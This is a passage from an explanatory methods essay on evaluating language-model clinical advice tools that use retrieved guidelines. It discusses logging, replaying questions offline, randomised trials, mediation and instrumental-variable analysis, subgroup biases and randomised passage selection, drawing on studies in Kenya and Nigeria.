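| Advice | The full prompt with the patient's data, the model version, the sampling settings and the complete answer |
| Reading | What appeared on the screen and when, and what the clinician opened or acknowledged |
| Decision | The clinician's plan before the advice and after it |
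| Patient | Drugs dispensed, test results and later health, for patients in every group |

The log should include the passages' full text because a link to a guideline leads to its current version, which may not be the one the model was given. Even a complete log may not reproduce an answer exactly. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) had a language model grade the same 50 answers 20 times at temperature 0, which should remove most random variation. The share marked correct still ranged from 30% to 38%. Across 2,000 grading calls, the provider reported seven different server configurations. A clinic should save any configuration label the provider returns and run each prompt several times when it repeats a test.

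Incomplete records of what clinicians saw can leave important questions unanswered. Penda could not tell whether the clinician treating the infant who died had seen the alerts because, according to Korom and colleagues, the software did not yet track acknowledgements and red alerts were not reliably visible. Timing also matters because some Penda clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had left to collect medicines, so advice about the prescription could arrive too late to change it.

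The comparison group needs the same records. A trial of retrieval could save the passages and answers that clinicians in this group did not see, as Penda saved the alerts it hid from clinicians without the tool.

### Two plans for every patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, received advice on it from a language model, and then wrote a revised plan. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care.

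The advice led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians, who judged both plans without being told which was which, found errors in 64% of the first plans. The error rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to the records, the model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. The benefit may have disappeared at these steps, but GPT-5 classified the recommendations and judged whether health workers had followed them, so the percentages depend on its accuracy. The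 study also had no group that revised its plans without advice, so some changes may have come from looking at the plans again rather than from the advice.

One case shows why a log should record the advice itself as well as the change to the plan. A health worker received advice from the model to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, but the plan no longer included a test to confirm it.

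The result also depended on who judged the plans. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors who saw only the written records found errors 16 points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about future risks, or the physicians more about the patients.

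### Replaying logged questions

If a clinic keeps good logs, a researcher can rerun its real questions offline, which is called replay. She can remove a retrieved passage, as in a laboratory ablation, or change a dose limit stated in it, and then compare the new advice with the original. No clinician sees the new advice, so she can use false evidence that would be unacceptable in live care.

The Nigerian team did something close to this. They suspected that the model gave poor advice partly because the health workers had recorded too little about their patients. So they replaced the symptoms and examination findings in each health worker's note with the physician's, kept the original diagnosis and plan, and asked the model for new advice with the original prompt. Laboratory test recommendations that brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that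 moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Prescription recommendations barely changed. Better information about the patient improved some of the advice, but the replay can't show whether the health workers would have followed it.

Other teams may soon be able to rerun AI Consult on records from the Kenyan trial. Agweyu and colleagues have published the tool's full instruction prompt and plan to release the de-identified records given to GPT-4o, its advice and the patients' outcomes. A researcher could remove the guideline summary from the prompt and count how many alerts change, if OpenAI still offers the same version of GPT-4o.

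### Sorting patients by whether the advice changed

Replay is most useful when combined with a randomised trial. Suppose a clinic randomly turns retrieval on for 1,000 patients and off for another 1,000, with one question per patient. The software runs the search and saves the passages in both groups. Afterwards, the team reruns all 2,000 questions with and without the passages. Pharmacists compare the two answers to each question without knowing which one used the passages or what the clinician prescribed.

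| What the passages do to the advice | Patients in each group | Right dose, retrieval off | Right dose, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 640 | 648 |
| Improve it | 140 | 77 | 112 |
| Make it worse | 60 | 43 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 760 | 792 |

Overall, 32 more patients per 1,000 get the right dose with retrieval. Better advice adds 35, worse advice subtracts 11, and the other 8 come from patients whose advice didn't change. Chance could easily produce a difference of 8. If that difference persisted in a larger trial, the evidence would have to be affecting doses in some way other than changing the advice, perhaps because clinicians trust the same dose more when they can see a source.

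Each row is a fair comparison because the team sorted patients using both answers for every patient, whichever one the clinician saw. Sorting them by whether the clinician changed her mind would have made the comparison unfair.

Random variation will put some patients in the wrong row unless the team runs each question many times both ways.

### When later questions depend on earlier advice

The example assumed one question per patient, but AI Consult ran at several points in a visit, and its early advice could change what the clinician later entered. Suppose a retrieved guideline leads the model to recommend measuring a child's oxygen level. The clinician measures it, the reading is low, and the model recommends a referral. If a researcher replays only the last step without the guideline, the low reading is still in the record, so the model probably still recommends a referral. The researcher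 could then conclude that the guideline had no effect, even though nobody would have measured the oxygen without it.

Replaying a later step therefore estimates the effect of the evidence at that step, given everything that had already happened. To estimate the evidence's effect on the whole visit, the researcher would have to guess what the clinician would have typed after different advice. She could have another language model play the clinician, but the result would depend on how well that model imitated a clinician.

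For the same reason, a team should sort patients by the first question the clinician asks about them, before receiving any advice on their case. This may still fail if each clinician works under one condition for months. At Penda, advice about earlier patients seemed to change what clinicians wrote about new ones. Randomising by patient reduces this problem, because each clinician then sees patients in both groups.

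### Randomising the tool does not randomise the response

A trial can randomise who gets a tool, but the patient's condition affects the tool's advice, and the clinician chooses whether to follow it. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians did not is therefore observational, even within a randomised trial.

Suppose the advice has no effect. Treatment fails for 1% of 1,000 patients with mild illness and 5% of 1,000 with severe illness. Clinicians follow the advice for 800 of the mild cases but only 400 of the severe ones. Treatment fails for 28 of the 1,200 patients whose clinicians followed the advice (2.3%) and 32 of the other 800 (4.0%), so the advice appears to prevent over 40% of failures.

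Mediation analysis is a way to estimate how much of a tool's effect passes through the clinician's decision, using the direct and indirect effects defined earlier. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists the conditions it needs. Random assignment prevents hidden factors from influencing both who gets the tool and either the decision or the outcome. But a hidden factor, such as severity of illness, may still influence both the decision and the outcome. The tool may also change a factor that influences both. For example, it may prompt a blood pressure reading that changes both the prescription and whether the patient gets a referral.

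*Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* adds that nobody can test from the data whether a hidden factor links the decision to the outcome. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) warns that without sequential ignorability, the standard set of assumptions about hidden factors, a typical experiment can't even show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) recommends a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. If a slight tendency for clinicians to ignore advice about sicker patients would be enough, the estimate is weak evidence.

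Claims about mediation can easily go beyond the data. Agweyu and colleagues write that, in the earlier Penda study, better documentation and adherence to standards "mediated" the reductions in errors. Korom and colleagues found longer notes and fewer errors in the group with the tool, but they did not estimate how much of the reduction in errors came through the change in notes. Reviewers also judged the errors from those notes, so better notes could lower the error count without any change in care.

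A stronger design changes the intermediate step directly. The software can easily change the advice by showing some clinicians the answer written without the passages. It can't control the clinician's decision but can influence it, for instance by displaying the advice more prominently in a random half of cases. Imai notes that such designs depend on the assumption that the manipulation has no direct effect on the outcome. Prominent advice would break this assumption if it distracted clinicians from something else in the record.

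### Adjusting for advice that nobody read

If clinicians read only some of the advice, the difference between the trial's groups understates the effect of reading it. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without a tool and 1.8% with it, and clinicians with the tool read its advice in 40% of visits. If unread advice has no effect, the whole difference of 0.2 percentage points comes from those visits, where the effect is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5 percentage points.

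This calculation uses random assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes whether clinicians read the advice but doesn't affect patients in any other way. The second condition is doubtful here because Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from earlier alerts, so the tool could also have helped patients in visits where nobody read any advice. The calculation would then attribute that benefit to the 40% and overstate the effect of reading.

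Randomly displaying some of the advice more prominently would give a better instrument. All the clinicians would have the tool and could learn from it, so that learning would affect the comparison less. The team could estimate the effect of reading the advice by dividing the difference in outcomes between more and less prominent advice by the difference in how often clinicians read each.

If the trial is too small, the estimate will be imprecise with either instrument. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.2-point difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, and dividing by 0.4 widens it to about −0.5 to 1.5. The result also applies only to visits in which clinicians chose to read the advice or read it because it was prominent. These may be the hardest cases, so requiring all clinicians to read all the advice might help much less.

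A per-protocol analysis leaves out patients whose care departed from the trial's plan. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 33 patients, all from the comparison group, because their clinicians belonged to a different group from the one recorded. The adjusted odds ratio stayed at 0.77, which suggests that mix-ups between the groups mattered little. The analysis did not exclude patients for having clinicians who ignored the tool, so it doesn't estimate the effect of following the advice.

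### Visits with citations or alerts

If the tool affects which visits show a citation or an alert, studying only those visits makes the groups no longer comparable. Researchers may want to exclude the other visits because they seem to dilute the effect.

In the first Penda study, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common with the tool across all visits and 31.5% less common among visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis. The tool may well help most when it finds a serious problem. However, red alerts at the first check became less common only among clinicians with the tool, so the red-alert visits with the tool probably involved different kinds of patients and mistakes from those without it.

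Comparing error rates only among red-alert visits can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Without the tool, 450 of 1,000 visits trigger a red alert, and 225 of those (50%) end in an error. With the tool, clinicians learn to avoid the mistakes that triggered 100 of the alerts, 20 of which would have led to errors. The other 350 visits are harder, and 205 end in an error whether or not the clinician sees the alert. The error rate among red-alert visits rises to 59% (205/350), so the tool seems to make care worse even though it prevented 20 errors. The bias could also favour the tool. For example, when clinicians revise a record after an alert, they trigger more checks, which could add red-alert visits with only minor problems.

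Adjusting for something the tool changed has the same flaw. Korom and colleagues report fewer treatment errors with the tool among visits of the same length, and suggest that the tool reduces errors. But the tool lengthened visits from a median of 13.0 minutes to 16.4. A 16-minute visit with the tool may be a simple case prolonged by alerts, while a visit of that length without the tool is more likely to be a complicated case.

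Comparing only diagnosed patients can cause a similar problem. The Kenyan trial compared how many patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, but AI Consult could have affected who received the diagnosis, so the diagnosed patients in the two groups may not be comparable. Including everyone assessed preserves the randomized comparison. On that basis, 0.8% of patients in the AI group started treatment, compared with 1.3% in the other group.

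To solve this problem for citations, the team can run the search for every patient in both groups and define the subgroup by what the search found. It can then compare patients for whom a relevant guideline was available, whether or not the software gave it to the model. If the trial randomises by clinician, the patients in this subgroup could still differ between the two groups, because clinicians may learn to ask different questions.

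### Randomising which passages the model receives

Ordinary logs can't show what a passage is worth if the search never retrieves it. Behnam and Wang study this problem in systems that store notes from past conversations, called memories, and retrieve some of them for each new question. They tested their method on benchmarks with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and no patients or clinicians took part. The same mathematics applies to guideline passages, though, and it begins with a simple product:

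effect of having a passage in the library = probability of retrieving it × its effect once retrieved

A guideline might raise the share of correct doses by 20 percentage points whenever the model reads it. If the search retrieves it for only 5% of relevant questions, adding it to the library raises the share by 1 point. If the search never retrieves it, adding it has no effect, however useful it would be. On one benchmark, the search never retrieved 54% of the memories that the answers required. Deleting one of these memories changed nothing, so a researcher could easily conclude it was useless.

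Behnam and Wang solve this by reserving some places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. The highest-ranked memories fill the other places as usual. In one set-up, two places are random, the candidate pool contains 32 memories, and the system answers a question 90 times. The software divides the resulting 180 random places evenly, so each candidate gets five or six. Independent draws would leave about a third of the candidates with fewer than five. A memory's estimated effect is the average score of the answers written with it minus the average score of those written without it.

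This made it easier to identify the memories that the answers required. The estimates ranked a required memory above an unnecessary one 66% of the time, compared with 54% when memories were randomly removed from the store. Random choices lowered answer quality by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be due to chance. The largest losses came on questions for which the ordinary search had already found the right evidence.

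A clinical version could give the model the four highest-ranked passages and choose the fifth at random from ten that experts consider accurate and relevant. In 5,000 visits with questions about kidney function and drug doses, each candidate would appear about 500 times. If clinicians prescribed the right dose in 84% of the visits with a particular passage and 80% of those without it, its estimated effect would be 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 7.4. This effect is relative to the other nine candidates, since one of them is used whenever this passage is not. If the software chose some passages more often for certain patients, researchers would also need to record each passage's probability of selection to correct for this.

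The method would be harder to use in a clinic than on a benchmark. Behnam and Wang built their candidate pools partly from memories they knew the answers required, and the practical rules they tried for choosing candidates missed nearly all of those memories. They could also repeat the same question 90 times. Each patient's visit happens only once, so a clinic would have to average over different patients, which could hide a passage that helps only a few of them. The random place also can't measure the effect of a guideline that always ranks first, because the model never answers without it. Estimating that effect in live care would require sometimes withholding the guideline, which raises the ethical problems described earlier. Replay avoids those problems when the question is only about the advice.

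### Guideline revisions, index updates and search outages

Sometimes the evidence changes without a researcher arranging it. Researchers can study these natural experiments using existing records, but something else usually changes at the same time.

When a guideline committee lowers metformin's limit from 1,000 mg to 500 mg, the retrieved passage changes, but clinicians also hear about the revision from colleagues, pharmacists and professional bodies. Suppose the share of prescriptions above the new limit falls from 12% to 7% in clinics with retrieval, and from 12% to 9% in clinics that have the same model without it. If prescribing would have changed equally in both groups without retrieval, then retrieval accounts for 2 of the 5 points. But clinics that buy retrieval may also be quicker to follow new guidelines. One check is to compare how the two groups responded to earlier revisions,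 before either had the tool.

A guideline may enter the system's index some time after it is published, which can help a researcher separate the effect of retrieving it from the effect of its publication. If a guideline comes out in March and the vendor adds it in May, the researcher can compare prescriptions just before and after the update, when most of the publicity has passed. The main danger is that the vendor may change the model, the ranking method or the instructions in the same release. Vendors may also add the most important guidelines first, so those added late may be ones that clinicians were slow to adopt anyway.

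A search outage removes the evidence for a few hours while the model still answers without it. Comparing those hours with the same hours on other days could mislead, because outages may happen when clinics are busiest and the same fault may cut off laboratory results. Clinicians who see an error message may also look elsewhere or wait for the search to return. The log should therefore include questions that clinicians tried to ask and abandoned, because those who went ahead may have had easier or more urgent cases.

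The researcher can check all three by replaying the questions with the old and new evidence, or with the search on and off, and picking out those for which the advice stays the same. If clinicians saw only the advice and not the passages, the change in evidence should have made little difference to these patients. If their prescriptions still changed, something else was probably responsible, and it may have affected the other patients too.
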